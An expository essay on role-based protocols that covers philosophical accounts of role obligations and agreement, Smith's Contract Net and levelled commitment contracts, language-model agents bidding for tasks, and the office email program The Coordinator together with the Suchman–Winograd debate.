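# Role-Based Protocols and What It Means to Agree to a Role

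## Protocols, roles and what agreeing to a role means

A protocol is a set of rules by which independent actors coordinate. The rules fix which roles take part in an interaction, what the holder of each role may or must do, and what those acts mean. *0003* (Hardman, 2018), a design document for software that handles digital credentials, defines a protocol as a recipe for a stateful interaction, which is one where what can happen next depends on what has already happened. Its examples are ordering food at a restaurant, buying a house, playing chess and going through airport security. In chess, for instance, a player cannot checkmate before the game has started.

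Computer scientists care about protocols because organisations want their programs to interact even when they never see each other's code. Philosophers have approached the same subject by asking what a sister or a bus driver owes to others because of that role, and whether the obligation depends on having agreed to the role.

### The vocabulary in one auction

An auction has only two roles, auctioneer and bidder, however many people take part. The example comes from *Roles, Participants, Parties, and Controllers*, a companion to Hardman's document and one of the design papers (RFCs) of Aries, a project for building such credential software. Suppose forty people have come to bid on lot 12, and a collector who could not come has set a program to bid online, up to £300. The people, the program and the auction house are all actors, since an actor is anything that can fill a role. The collector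 is a principal, because the program bids on her behalf and she pays if it wins. The program is her agent, as a friend bidding for her by telephone would be. Binding assigns actors to roles for one enactment of the protocol, which here runs from the opening of lot 12 to the fall of the hammer. Lot 13 is a new enactment, in which the auctioneer may hand over the gavel and bid.

The Aries RFCs describe a role as a perspective on the interaction. This perspective is reflected in what others expect of the role's holder, the messages the holder can use, and the rules for moving from one state to the next. At the auction, everyone expects the auctioneer to open the lot, only bidders can bid, and a bid made after the hammer falls has no effect.

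Hardman describes the parties to a protocol as peers who interact by mutual consent, without an overseer, and with what he calls a "(hopefully) shared understanding" of the rules. Many other protocols have an overseer. An auction house, for example, sets the conditions of sale, decides who may bid and excludes people who do not pay. It is an institution, meaning a body or system that sets and enforces the rules and admits actors to roles.

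### A role is not its holder

When a soccer referee says "foul", it is a foul and the state of the game changes, but a player who says it changes nothing. A fan who posts "foul by Smith" may inform or mislead readers but cannot put a foul on the record. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2025) uses this example to introduce speech act theory, the branch of philosophy that treats utterances as actions. The effect of saying "foul" depends on the role the speaker holds at the time, so a referee who shouts it from the stands on her day off has no more power to call a foul than any other fan.

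Sociologists distinguish more finely between a person, the position the person occupies and the role that goes with the position. *The position fields of technology* (Schulz-Schaeffer, 2016) extends the distinction to objects. One example is the dumb waiter, a piece of furniture that came into English middle-class houses in the eighteenth century. It kept dishes and drinks within reach, so that a family could talk at dinner without servants overhearing. It took over part of a servant's role but remained a kind of table. Schulz-Schaeffer uses such cases against actor-network theory, a school of sociology that analyses people and things together as parts of one network, and whose writers claim that roles determine the identity of whatever holds them. He finds this exaggerated, and doubts that a fisherman in Saint-Brieuc Bay, in France, becomes a very different man because his job now includes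 cultivating the scallops he plans to harvest.

His narrower view is the useful one for protocols. A role involves only a small part of its holder, so one actor can hold several roles, and a program can replace a human bidder without anyone else at the auction having to change what they do.

### Who acts and who answers

When programs fill roles, "who did it?" can have more than one correct answer. The Aries RFCs illustrate this with a remote chess game between Bob and Carol. The software agents that exchange the messages are the participants. Bob and Carol are the controllers because they choose the moves, and the parties because they are responsible for getting the game played. The controller and the party need not be the same. If an institution that issues credentials leaves the decisions to an AI system, the AI system is the controller and the institution remains the issuer.

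A second example shows how responsibility shifts when one protocol runs inside another. Alice asks a travel agent, also named Bob, to arrange a vacation, and the two of them are the parties to that arrangement. Bob then calls a hotel. The parties to the booking protocol are Bob and the concierge; Alice approves the result but does none of the work. Bob can drop this hotel and try another without changing anything he has settled with Alice. Aries defines a party as an entity directly responsible for achieving the protocol's goals, which fits Bob well. The definition is less help to a hotel that has kept a room empty and needs to know whether to bill Bob or Alice. Whoever has to pay that bill is called the principal, and a protocol designed only to move messages may not specify who that is.

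### Four ways into a role

An auction uses all the common ways of filling a role. The auction house assigns a member of staff to conduct the sale. At a village auction, anyone can claim the role of bidder by raising a hand, without approval. The auctioneer chooses an offer, usually the highest, and the person who made it becomes the buyer. A larger house admits bidders before the sale, checking their identity, perhaps taking a deposit, and handing out numbered paddles.

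These routes differ in how much the holder has to do. Someone who claims a role or makes an offer acts before holding the role, and that act might count as acceptance. Admission requires an act from each side, and the applicant's usually includes accepting the house rules. Assignment can happen without the holder doing anything.

Outside the saleroom, people are often assigned roles, and these can be burdensome. Moreau (2023), in *Morality and Institutional Role Obligations*, uses "institution" more broadly, to mean any set of practices that puts people into publicly recognised positions, including the family and the custom of hosting guests. Among the Métis, an Indigenous people in Canada, women acquire the role of water-keeper at birth, along with an obligation to collect and purify the community's water. Moreau argues that many such roles do not reflect their holders' choices and that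 people can leave them only at great personal sacrifice.

### Three things called agreement

When people say that two parties agree on a protocol, they may mean that both use the same message format, that both read the messages the same way, or that each has committed to doing what its role requires. Much confusion about automated dealings comes from establishing a shared format and then talking as if the parties had also committed to their roles.

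Chopra and colleagues give the example of "quote", which can mean either the last price at which a stock traded or an offer to sell. Two trading programs could exchange correctly formatted quotes while the owner of one mistook the other's last traded prices for offers. Early languages for software agents tried to define a message's meaning by the sender's beliefs and intentions. Chopra and colleagues object that outsiders cannot see these, and they would define a message by the commitments it creates between the parties.

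People can agree on what an action means without being obliged to take it. For example, a spectator at an auction who knows that a raised hand means a bid can avoid bidding by not raising one.

The word "accept" can blur the difference between doing what a role requires and undertaking to do it. Schulz-Schaeffer quotes the sociologist Michel Callon, for whom a successful innovation comes from defining roles and attributing them to "actors who accept them". Callon's actors include scallop larvae, which accept their role by anchoring themselves to collectors that scientists had put in the sea. A larva that anchors does what the role requires, but it has undertaken nothing, so it makes no sense to reproach it if it drifts off. The same may be true of software that returns the message "accepted", unless some principal takes responsibility for the message.

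### When taking a role is agreeing to it

Philosophers disagree about whether a role can bind someone who never agreed to it. Michael Hardimon's article "Role Obligations" (1994) is a central text in the dispute. Hardimon defines a role obligation as a moral requirement that comes with an institutional role. The role's function determines what the requirement is, and the role itself gives the requirement its force. In *External Justifications and Institutional Roles*, Simmons (2000) describes Hardimon as attacking a "standard view" on which people acquire the obligations of a job by signing on for it, while obligations they did not sign on for, such as a sister's, are dubious, if they exist at all. Hardimon thinks this view distorts morality and leaves out something vital even about jobs. Simmons replies that a more careful version of the standard view is true.

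Sciaraffa (*European Journal of Philosophy*, 2011) argues that identifying with a role gives people a reason to keep its duties, because they gain meaning and self-determination by acting on it. The draft paper *All Together Now* defends a conventionalist account. Society needs institutions and institutions come with roles, so a role's duties bind unless they conflict with weightier moral considerations. On that account nobody has to justify each duty separately, just as nobody has to show that each law in a decent legal system is necessary.

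These answers suit families and states best. Strangers who meet to trade have no shared life to identify with, so the natural account seems to be that they agree to their roles. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert has explained what this agreement consists of in more detail than most.

In an example from Gilbert's *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation* (1993), Mike proposes that he walk the dog at three and that Jane feed it at five, and Jane says that's fine. This is enough for an agreement, because each has openly expressed willingness to accept the plan together with the other, and this is common knowledge, meaning roughly that it is out in the open between them. Gilbert rejects the usual analysis of an agreement as an exchange of promises, because the obligations in an agreement begin and end together. If Mike and Jane had exchanged promises, Mike would have been obligated as soon as he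 spoke, a moment before Jane, and if he then forgot the walk, Jane's promise would still bind her. Gilbert instead describes an agreement as a joint decision, which produces a joint commitment. A person can change her mind about a private decision at will, but the parties to a joint commitment can only undo it together.

Gilbert's later *Joint Commitment* (2015) adds that the parties thereby gain the standing to demand performance and to rebuke whoever fails. If Anna and Marco have agreed to wait until Roberta arrives, Anna can tell Marco not to walk away, but a passer-by cannot, at least not on the same ground. The account also allows for the kinds of arrangement that protocols set up. By default nobody can withdraw alone, but background understandings can allow one party to do so, and an earlier joint commitment can empower one party to make new ones for both, as when a couple agree that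 one of them will decide where they go. Conditions of sale at an auction work in much this way when they let a bidder retract before the hammer falls and let the hammer bind buyer and seller at once.

Gilbert also does not require the parties to know each other. She imagines emailing someone she knows only by name and offering to answer all of that person's messages if they answer all of hers. A reply of "Yes" seems to be enough.

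An actor has undertaken a role, rather than merely conformed to it, when the actor knows the terms, could have refused them, and has done something that signals acceptance.

The signal matters because it is the only evidence others have. *All Together Now* extends this point to social conventions in general, which would collapse if they depended on facts that the participants could not observe. Among the Azande of central Africa, an oracle identified witches by giving poison to an animal and seeing whether it died. Although there were no witches, the practice settled quarrels because everybody could see whether the animal had died. But a signal without a decision behind it is not agreement. In one of Gilbert's cases, Betty has not agreed to buy a house even though she signed the contract, because a trickster covered it up and she thought she was giving an autograph.

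Taylor (2013), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that even a freely chosen occupation works badly as a promise, because people often know too little about its duties when they take it up. Hardimon likewise denies that role obligations are transparent, according to the summary on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers. A written protocol makes the duties easier to know, because anyone can read the list of messages and rules before joining, though they may not do so. There is also a limit on how selectively an actor can accept a role. Moreau observes that a role has a core of obligations which the holder cannot deny without giving up the role. When King Lear disinherits Cordelia, he says that he has no such daughter, not that his daughter will get nothing. Similarly, an auctioneer who refuses to take bids has stopped being the auctioneer.

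Gilbert herself would drop the condition that a person must be free to refuse. If Ben agrees at gunpoint to marry Emily, Simmons and many other philosophers say that he has not really agreed, or that the agreement does not bind him. Gilbert says that he decided to agree, knew that he was doing it, and now has the obligation that comes with any agreement, though he may be right to break it. The disagreement is partly about the word "obligation". Gilbert means an obligation that lasts as long as the agreement does, whatever else is true, and does not settle what Ben ought to do all things considered. Her opponents mean one that does settle it. She is also talking about everyday agreements, not contract law.

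Even if Gilbert is right about Ben, the possibility of refusal is still useful as evidence of agreement. A program that can only answer "accept" would send that answer whatever the terms, so the answer is not evidence of agreement to these terms. If anyone had a choice, it was the principal who installed the program, so any agreement would be the principal's.

To understand how a protocol handles all this, we can ask who wrote it, how its roles are filled, what a holder undertakes, what happens when a holder fails or wants to leave, and who is accountable. The auction house wrote the conditions, and it appoints the auctioneer and admits the bidders. The winner of lot 12 undertakes to pay, and a buyer who defaults may lose a deposit and the right to bid again. It is usually clear who is accountable, but less so if a fault makes the collector's program bid £3,000 instead of £300. The house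 will say that the collector registered, read the conditions and sent the program to bid for her. Like Betty, she will say that she never decided on that price.

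## Roles filled by bidding in the Contract Net

The Contract Net is a reverse auction in which a machine with a task announces it and machines that could do it bid for the work. The engineer Reid Smith designed it for networks of computers that solve a problem together without a central machine to assign the parts. In such a network, a machine with a task must find a suitable idle machine, while idle machines look for suitable tasks. Smith (1980) calls this the connection problem in *The Contract Net Protocol*.

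Each machine, or node, can hold two roles, manager and contractor. The manager of a task announces it, monitors the work and processes the results, and the contractor carries out the task. A node becomes a manager when it has a task to give away and a contractor when it wins the bidding for one, so nobody appoints either in advance. Each role lasts only as long as the contract.

### From announcement to report

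Smith's example is a network that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Some of its nodes have sensors but little processing power. Others can process a lot of data but have no sensors, so they act as managers and look for sensor nodes to send them readings.

Node 25 begins by broadcasting a task announcement. The announcement contains a short description of the task with node 25's position, an eligibility rule, a list of what a bid must contain, and a deadline. Here only nodes that have a sensor and lie in area A may bid, and they must give their position and the name and type of each sensor. The eligibility rule saves messages because nodes that fail it do not reply.

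An eligible sensor node ranks the announcements it has received by each manager's distance and bids to the nearest manager just before that manager's deadline. Node 42 bids with three sensors, S1 and S2 of one type and T1 of another. The manager, node 25, compares the bids, picks a set of bidders that covers its area with a suitable mix of sensors, and sends node 42 an award for S1 and S2 only. Node 42 then sends back signal data in interim reports or a final report.

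Node 25 chooses a set of contractors that is spread out and varied, while node 42 chooses a manager that is close to it. Neither node has to know how the other ranks its options.

A contractor can split its task, announce the parts and become the manager of the agents that win them. It is then a contractor in one contract and a manager in another.

A manager that already knows which node is suitable can skip the announcement and bidding and send that node a directed award. The node may refuse and give its reasons, whereas a node that has bid cannot refuse the award. This difference makes sense if the bid itself counts as consent.

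Smith ran all this in CNET, a program that simulates such a network. The sensing example shows that the messages are enough to set up the network, but it does not measure whether bidding works faster or better than another method. Smith calls the detailed choices about bidding tentative. His reason for expecting reliability is that a manager can detect that its contractor has failed and announce the job again.

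### The message that binds

In Smith's version, a bid binds the bidder, and the award makes the bidder a contractor without any further reply. Smith considered letting nodes refuse awards, but this would require at least one more message per contract. Because nodes can't refuse awards, a node with several bids outstanding can win several contracts at once, which it puts in a queue.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, later wrote standards for conversations between software agents. In the Request protocol (FIPA, 2002), one agent asks another to do something, and the other may refuse or agree. An agent that agrees must then report success or failure. If the action is quick, it can leave out the "agree" message, and the requester then learns of the agreement only from the result.

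FIPA's version of the Contract Net starts with a call for proposals. Each recipient must propose or refuse before a deadline, and the initiator then accepts one proposal, several or none, and rejects the rest. FIPA defines the meaning of messages in terms of the sender's beliefs and intentions, but it describes this protocol in terms of commitment. The proposer cannot withdraw a proposal and becomes committed to doing the job when the initiator accepts it.

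The rules for leaving a role are less developed. The initiator can cancel at any point, and the other agent replies either that the interaction is over or that the cancellation failed. A contractor has no such right. If it does not finish the job, it sends a failure message, and the standard does not specify what it then owes. FIPA explicitly does not address the effects of cancelling actions.

### The price of leaving

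In Smith's protocol, the manager can also terminate a contract and its subcontracts without penalty. This is harmless among nodes that cooperate on one problem, but a contractor that is a separate business would lose money if it had already bought fuel for the job.

Suppose a haulier with one truck accepts a job at 50 that will cost 40, for a profit of 10. Another customer then offers a job for the same day with a profit of 25. If the first contract is unbreakable, the haulier stays and makes 10. If the haulier can leave by paying a penalty, switching is more profitable only when the penalty is below 15. At a penalty of 8, the haulier leaves and makes 17. The first customer receives the 8 and is better off if a replacement costs less than 58.

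Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, studied levelled commitment contracts, which fix the job, the price and an exit penalty for each side. Such a contract is as firm as an ordinary one if the penalties are prohibitive, and commits neither side if they are zero. Either party can leave by paying its penalty, without asking the other or giving a reason. On Gilbert's account of agreement, leaving need not be a violation, because the parties agreed beforehand that either may withdraw alone.

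Sandholm and Lesser object to the alternative of a contract that lists what happens in each possible event. They argue that the parties cannot foresee every event, that the list becomes unmanageable as events combine, and that a party may lie about an event that only it observes.

The threshold of 15 assumes that the haulier ignores what the customer might do. Suppose the customer can also leave by paying 8, and there is an even chance that it will. The haulier makes 17 by leaving now. If it waits, it has an even chance of collecting 8 and then taking the better job, for 33 in all, and an even chance of being left with 10. The average is 21.5, so the haulier waits, assuming the second offer stays open. The customer may reason in the same way, and both can end up keeping a contract that neither wants.

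So it is not obvious that a right to leave helps anyone. Sandholm and Lesser proved that it can, even when both parties play this waiting game. Their model has two parties who care only about their average gain. Each may receive an outside offer, the two offers are independent, and both parties know the probabilities. (Sandholm and Lesser call the paying side the contractor, the reverse of Smith's usage. In what follows the contractor does the work and the customer pays.)

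They showed that exit penalties can make a deal possible where no fixed contract would be. In their example, the customer could get the work done elsewhere for between 0 and 100, averaging 50, so it will not sign a fixed contract for more than 50. The contractor could earn between 0 and 110 elsewhere, averaging 55, so it will not sign for less than 55. No fixed price suits both. With a price of 52.5 and exit penalties of 30 for the customer and 20 for the contractor, the customer's expected cost falls to about 46 and the contractor's expected income rises to about 62. Both gain because each can leave to take an unusually good outside offer.

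They also proved that for any fixed contract there is a levelled one that leaves both sides better off on average, if there is some chance that the customer will find a price below what the contractor can expect to earn elsewhere. (It also works the other way round, if the contractor may get an offer above the customer's expected outside price. In each case the outside offers need a limit.)

The proof constructs the better contract. Suppose the original contract has a fixed price of 50 and the contractor expects 45 elsewhere. The new contract raises the price to 51, lets the customer leave by paying a penalty of 6, and sets the contractor's own penalty so high that the contractor never leaves. The contractor now expects 51 whether the customer stays and pays the price or leaves, since 45 plus the penalty is also 51. The customer leaves only for an offer below 45. If there is a one in four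 chance of such an offer, and these offers average 35, the customer then pays an average of 41 instead of 50 and saves 9. Otherwise the customer pays 1 more than before. Overall, the customer saves an average of 1.5.

The result fails in some cases where the contractor must turn down a sure offer before the customer's other offers come in. If the contractor's remaining alternative is worth no more than the average price the customer pays elsewhere after leaving, the customer's exit costs the contractor at least as much as it saves the customer, and no penalty can make both better off than a fixed contract would.

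Mitsubishi used levelled commitment in an electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan. The model makes the strong assumption that everyone knows the probabilities involved. When both sides face uncertain offers, one party's mistaken beliefs can also hurt the other.

### Overcommitment, message costs and dishonest bids

Contractors often bid for more jobs than they can do, because they expect to lose most of them. Smith limits this by letting only idle nodes bid, one bid at a time, but a node's earlier bids may still be open when it makes a new one. Allowing only one open bid would prevent overcommitment, but nodes would stay idle until they found out that they had lost. FIPA's proposals are binding, so a haulier who wins two jobs for one truck has to fail at one of them.

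Exit penalties let the haulier leave a contract, and they also reduce the computation needed before bidding. Under fixed contracts, a careful bidder has to check that it could handle all its pending bids if every one won. Sandholm and Lesser report that such checks often take up a major part of a bidding program's computation. A bidder that can leave contracts can bid on a rough estimate and drop the ones it can't handle. Agents could leave and rejoin contracts in endless loops, so Sandholm and Lesser suggest penalties that rise with time.

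The Contract Net also requires many messages. If an initiator sends FIPA's call to 100 agents and all of them propose, a single job takes 100 calls, 100 proposals, 100 acceptances or rejections and at least one report. A plain request takes two or three messages. Smith saved messages by not notifying losing bidders, but FIPA added the rejections back. For heavily loaded networks, Smith reversed the process so that idle nodes advertise themselves and managers send them work directly. *COALESCE* (2025), a paper on outsourcing among language-model agents, still lists communication overhead, congestion and simple handling of failed tasks among the Contract Net's weaknesses.

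The nodes in Smith's network cooperate, and none of them gains by listing a sensor it lacks, so dishonesty hardly arises. Between competing firms, however, a bidder can win work by overstating what it can do, and the protocol has no step for checking this. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) finds that existing agent protocols, including Google's Agent2Agent, still do not adequately separate capabilities that an agent merely claims from those that someone has attested.

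### Language models as bidders

Designers have revived the Contract Net for agents built on language models. *LLM-X* (2026) describes an exchange where people's personal agents issue calls for proposals to one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) restates Smith's steps with bids that contain an estimated completion time, a confidence level and the resources needed. Node 42 could fill in its bid from a list of its sensors, but a language model has to predict its own performance, so its bid can be badly wrong without any dishonesty.

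Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, measured how wrong models are about their own performance. They gave six models released in 2025 the same 93 software repairs from real projects, and asked each model beforehand how likely it was to succeed and how many tokens (the units of text that models process and users pay for) it would use. The models had similar success rates, between 75% and 81%, but the average chance of success they predicted ranged from 61% to 93%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview forecast about 1,800 tokens per task and used about 56,000. Only the two Claude models forecast success more accurately than quoting the average success rate every time would have.

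Errors in models' forecasts of their own success decide who gets the work. Fradkin and Krishnan computed each model's break-even bid from its own forecasts, with a $2 penalty for failure. If an attempt costs 10 cents, a model that forecasts a 93% chance of success breaks even at about 26 cents, and one that forecasts 63% breaks even at $1.33. The simulated buyer would pay at most a random amount below $1. Gemini won 85% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5%, although both solved 81% of the tasks. The payment rule gave bidders no reason to misstate their costs, but it did not help bidders that misjudged them.

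The six models also competed live for 50 of the repairs. The market solved 29, against 24 for GPT-5.2 working alone in the same set-up, and used about a third more tokens, partly because several models inspected each task before bidding. A second run of the market solved only 23, and a single model that assigned the tasks to the same six workers solved 27. Because identical runs differed by six tasks, none of these gaps is reliable. Any benefit probably came from having several different models to try, and there is no good evidence that bidding chose among them better than a central assigner did.

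Correcting the bids seems to help. When Fradkin and Krishnan showed each model a summary of its own past results before it bid, the market solved 28. *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) builds the correction into the auction. It splits a question into steps, asks each model how confident it is on each step, adjusts that confidence using earlier results, subtracts a charge for cost, and gives the step to the model with the highest score. It reached 93.3% on 30 competition mathematics problems, against 89.5% for the stronger model alone, a difference of about one problem. The gain from 68.1% to 71.9% on 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning test, is better evidence. On scientific coding it gained almost nothing (44.4% against 44.2%), and Zhou and colleagues suspect that the correction, trained on competitive programming, did not carry over. The method needs one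 extra query for each step and eligible model.

In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) have agents learn to bid by trial and error. An agent buys a half-finished task, works on it and resells it to the next agent. If it pays 30, spends 5 on computing and sells for 42, it keeps 7. The language models stay unchanged, and a small separate network for each agent learns what to bid. When only one agent could buy at some step, it bid as little as possible, the agents before it could not cover their costs, and the market collapsed. Identical agents would bid each other's profit down to zero and have no reason to take part. When the agents were similar but not identical, they stayed profitable and solved more tasks than centrally controlled systems did.

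Winning a task also does not determine how many resources the winner may use on it. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) adds limits on resources and time to the contract, and a contractor that delegates cannot pass on more than its own budget. In the paper's tests, these limits cut token use by 90% in workflows that repeat a step many times, and no delegated budget exceeded the one it came from.

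Most of these bidders could not have declined. In Agora a formula turns a model's stated confidence into a bid, and Fradkin and Krishnan required every model to bid. Their market charged a model a penalty for failing and barred it from retrying the task, but the operator paid the running costs of every attempt, and the models had no outside owners to bear a loss. Fradkin and Krishnan envisage later versions in which outside parties supply the agents and pay for the tokens. An owner would then have reason to keep an agent from bidding on a job it was likely to fail, and the manager could hold the owner to the bid.

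## Conversational roles for office workers in The Coordinator

The Coordinator was an email program that asked office workers to label their messages as requests, promises, refusals and so on. Action Technologies, a Californian company, sold it in the 1980s. It was based on the ideas of Fernando Flores, the company's chairman and a former finance minister of Chile, and Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford. A message labelled as a promise committed its sender, as a bid does in the Contract Net. But The Coordinator's senders were employees, who often used the program because their employer had brought it in.

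### Speech acts

The philosopher J. L. Austin noticed that many utterances are neither true nor false. Someone who says "I pronounce you husband and wife" is marrying two people. If the speaker lacks the authority, the act fails, like the off-duty referee's "foul", but the sentence isn't false, because it doesn't describe anything. Commands, questions and apologies are similar.

John Searle later sorted speech acts into five kinds, which *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work* (Winograd, 1987) adopts. An assertive commits the speaker to the truth of a claim. With a directive, such as an order or a question, the speaker tries to get the hearer to do something. A commissive, such as a promise, commits the speaker to a future action. A declaration, such as pronouncing a couple married, makes what it announces true. An expressive, such as an apology, conveys a feeling.

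The theory separates the content of an utterance from its force, meaning the kind of act it performs. "You will finish by Thursday" has the same content whether it is a forecast or an order. The words alone often do not determine the force. Winograd's example is "It's time for lunch", which can be information or an instruction depending on who says it to whom. A speaker can also promise without using the word "promise", for example by answering "a dollar" when asked "Can you give me anything?" But the act must be known to the people involved, so an apology that nobody hears is not an apology. Gilbert's joint commitments similarly require each party's willingness to be common knowledge.

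### Requester and performer

Flores and Winograd were interested in how speech acts follow one another. Their basic pattern, the conversation for action, has two roles, a requester and a performer. Suppose a manager asks an analyst for a financial report she needs for a meeting on Thursday. The request comes with conditions of satisfaction, some stated (the Thursday deadline) and others taken for granted (the figures should be this year's). The state of the conversation determines what each of them can do next.

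| State | The requester may | The performer may |
|---|---|---|
| Request made | cancel it | promise, decline, make a counter-offer, or report that the job is already done |
| Counter-offer made | accept it, counter again, or cancel the request | back out |
| Promise made | cancel the request | report completion, or cancel, with or without a new promise |
| Completion reported | declare satisfaction, or reject the report | wait for the answer |

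If the analyst offers Friday instead, the manager can accept, and the analyst has then promised Friday. If he reports that the job is done and the manager is not satisfied, the conversation returns to its state after the promise. It ends when she declares herself satisfied, or earlier if one of them declines or cancels. Because a conversation can end without the work being done, Winograd distinguishes completion from satisfaction. A conversation is complete when neither party is waiting for the other, even if nobody ever wrote the report.

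The Coordinator built this pattern into its menus and prompts. A user who chose "Request" from a menu typed the message under the prompt "What is your request?" and could then set dates for a reply, for completion and for a reminder. The program did not try to interpret the text, so "Noon?" was an adequate request between two people who often had lunch together. When the recipient chose "Answer", a menu listed only the moves that made sense at that point, so "Decline" was no longer listed once they had promised. Choosing "Promise" produced the message "I promise to do as you request", and many users sent such ready-made messages without adding anything. Users could also list the promises they had made and the people waiting for their replies.

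The Coordinator's way of recording agreement is better than most. Opening a message does not commit the reader to anything, and the menu offers both acceptance and refusal. "I'll let you know by Thursday if I can do it" has its own label, so a person can take time to think without promising to do the work. By contrast, FIPA's Request protocol lets an agent leave out its "agree" message when the job is quick.

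The definition of a promise was looser, though. In *Computer Systems and the Design of Organizational Interaction* (Flores, Graves and colleagues, 1988), a promise can be "Okay", "You're the boss", a nod or, in some settings, a silence that both sides recognise. Someone who says "You're the boss" may be promising, but he is also giving a reason why he could not easily refuse. The table leaves out that reason because it ignores the ranks of requester and performer. Winograd mentions that the recipient might reply "You can't order me to do that!", and assigns this to a separate conversation about the first one. The diagram also does not cover what happens to someone who breaks a promise. Questions of rank and broken promises were left to the organisation.

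### The program in offices

Pacific Bell, a telephone company, tried the first version of The Coordinator with 15 employees who worked in different places and did different jobs. De Michelis (1990), in *Computer Support for Cooperative Work*, reports that there were no major difficulties, but that the employees considerably disliked the structured language and the emphasis on action. All 15 attended a four-hour course, and the person supporting them then had to spend at least two more hours with each, or at least 30 hours in total. De Michelis mainly blames the amount of training the program needed. This may understate the problems with the program itself, since the employees objected to what the training taught. They also doubted that the program was useful enough to justify the effort of learning it.

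GRE Personal Financial Management Services installed The Coordinator at 25 sites in Britain and one in Germany. A branch manager who wanted a commission cheque could send head office a request with a reply due the next day. Head office might answer that it needed more information, and the program logged any unexplained delay. The branch was the requester and head office was the performer, so the labels helped the weaker party chase the stronger one. De Michelis describes what GRE intended and how the requests worked, but gives no measurements of whether cheques arrived sooner.

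A third trial, at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation in 1985, used Contract, a similar program that Digital had written. Digital's engineers were largely unaware that most of their conversations involved some commitment. This supports Flores and Winograd's belief that people make promises without noticing, but it doesn't show whether they would be better off noticing every time.

Winograd later compared two other settings and reported that software of this kind had done much better at managing engineering change orders in a large manufacturing division than at structuring the dealings of researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. His rule of thumb is that people welcome explicit structure where they already work with forms and procedures, and resent it where they are used to ordinary email. This fits the Pacific Bell result reasonably well, though Winograd was one of the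 designers and gives no figures.

### Suchman's objection and Winograd's reply

Lucy Suchman, a researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, made the best-known case against the program in *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993). She argues that it carried "an agenda of discipline and control" over the people who used it. A journal reprinted the paper in 1994 with a reply by Winograd.

Part of her argument concerns speech-act theory, which, as Searle developed it, treats a speaker as having an intention and then expressing it. Researchers who study recordings of conversation find that the hearer's reactions shape what the speaker turns out to mean, sometimes before the sentence is over. A computer cannot reliably infer intentions from such talk, so The Coordinator made speakers label their own intentions, on the assumption that a clearly labelled intention is better than a vague one.

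Flores and colleagues recognized, however, that vagueness can be useful. Looking at one's watch and stacking up papers is socially different from telling a visitor "I request that you leave". They acknowledge that a user of The Coordinator could not easily make a tentative suggestion to see whether the other person would take it as a request. The program had a "free-form" option for messages without a label, but because the sender could have chosen "Request" instead, recipients could take a free-form message to mean that the sender was not asking for anything.

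Suchman also points out that The Coordinator's users had no say in how it labeled their communication. She contrasts them with teenagers whom the sociologist Harvey Sacks heard talking about cars. The teenagers called themselves "hotrodders", rather than using the adults' name for them, and decided for themselves who counted as one. The Coordinator's designers thought the way people communicated at work was faulty and supplied categories to improve it, along with a record that colleagues and managers could later use to call someone to account. Suchman quotes the designers as saying they had in mind workplaces where "the basic parameters of authority, obligation and cooperation are stable", and concludes that the program helps to reproduce the existing order.

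Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, answers with the story of his grandfather's shop. His grandfather began by paying for stock out of his pocket and putting the takings back into it. As the business grew he needed proper accounts, both for himself and because the tax authorities required more than his memory as a record. Two firms can only do business if their books have a common structure, and Winograd thinks requests and promises also need one in an organisation too large for everyone to know everyone else. He says he never claimed that the categories fully describe human conversation. He treats them as something to build with and judges them by whether the result is useful.

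He also concedes to Suchman that explicit commitments suit some workplaces better than others, that no set of categories captures everything that matters to the people involved, and that such a scheme succeeds only if the people whose work it represents help draw it up. By then Action Technologies was selling a graphical tool that let workers help describe their own procedures.

In her response, *Speech Acts and Voices*, Suchman (1995) accepts the use of categories but asks who defines them and for whom. She thinks The Coordinator's categories reflect managers' concerns, which is not oppressive in itself, but she criticizes the designers for presenting the categories as universal. Even if the program proved effective, she would ask whose interests the resulting order served. She acknowledges that her critique is based on what the designers wrote, not on a study of the program in use.

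Winograd's bookkeeping analogy shows why an organisation needs shared categories, and he seems clearly right about that. A branch could not chase head office for a cheque if the two had different ideas of what a request was. But his grandfather chose to start keeping books. The analogy does not cover an employee who has to record his promises in a system someone else chose, even if the system is a good one.

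Both sides of the dispute agree that software for coordinating people tends to fail when users cannot change its protocol. Users of The Coordinator could write whatever they liked inside a message, but the program fixed the list of acts and their possible order. Even changing the wording required programmers. People preparing the Italian version learned that "request" was the wrong word, because in Italy only the government requests and other people "invite". Suchman cites field reports from 1986 and 1990 in which users took up some parts of the program and ignored others. She suggests that the program's successes may owe more to users' ability to adapt it in this way than to the theory behind it. The evidence is suggestive at best, because none of these trials compared a fixed version with one that users could alter.

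### Enrolment and the cost of leaving

Angela Walch, a former law professor who writes about blockchain governance, has described what it is like to be inside a protocol, and her account fits the office workers better than either side's theory does. *The Protocol System Experience* defines a protocol system as any group of people acting in relation to a rule, which includes families, churches, professions and nations. Walch deliberately leaves consent out of the definition, along with belief in the rules, loyalty, a common goal and even awareness that the system exists, because she doubts that any systems would be left if she required them. The definition covers nearly all group activity, and she offers it as a way of looking at things, not as a tested theory. But it has the advantage that nobody can infer from it that people who take part agreed to do so.

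Walch's main example is Edward VIII. He was third in line to the British throne at his birth in 1894, and his christening a few weeks later made him a member of the Church of England, which he would head if he became king. He became king in January 1936 and wanted to marry Wallis Simpson, who was getting divorced. The Church opposed remarriage after divorce, and that December he gave up the throne. He kept his wealth and many of his privileges, but his relations with his family never recovered. She calls this protocol overlap, meaning that the roles of king, head of the Church and family member were tied together, so he could not leave one and keep the others as they were.

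Other people are enrolled in more ordinary ways, such as when parents choose a child's religion. Some believe they are choosing freely when a role they already hold has determined their choice. Walch calls this protocol determinism and gives the example of a woman who becomes a doctor because being a daughter in her family requires it.

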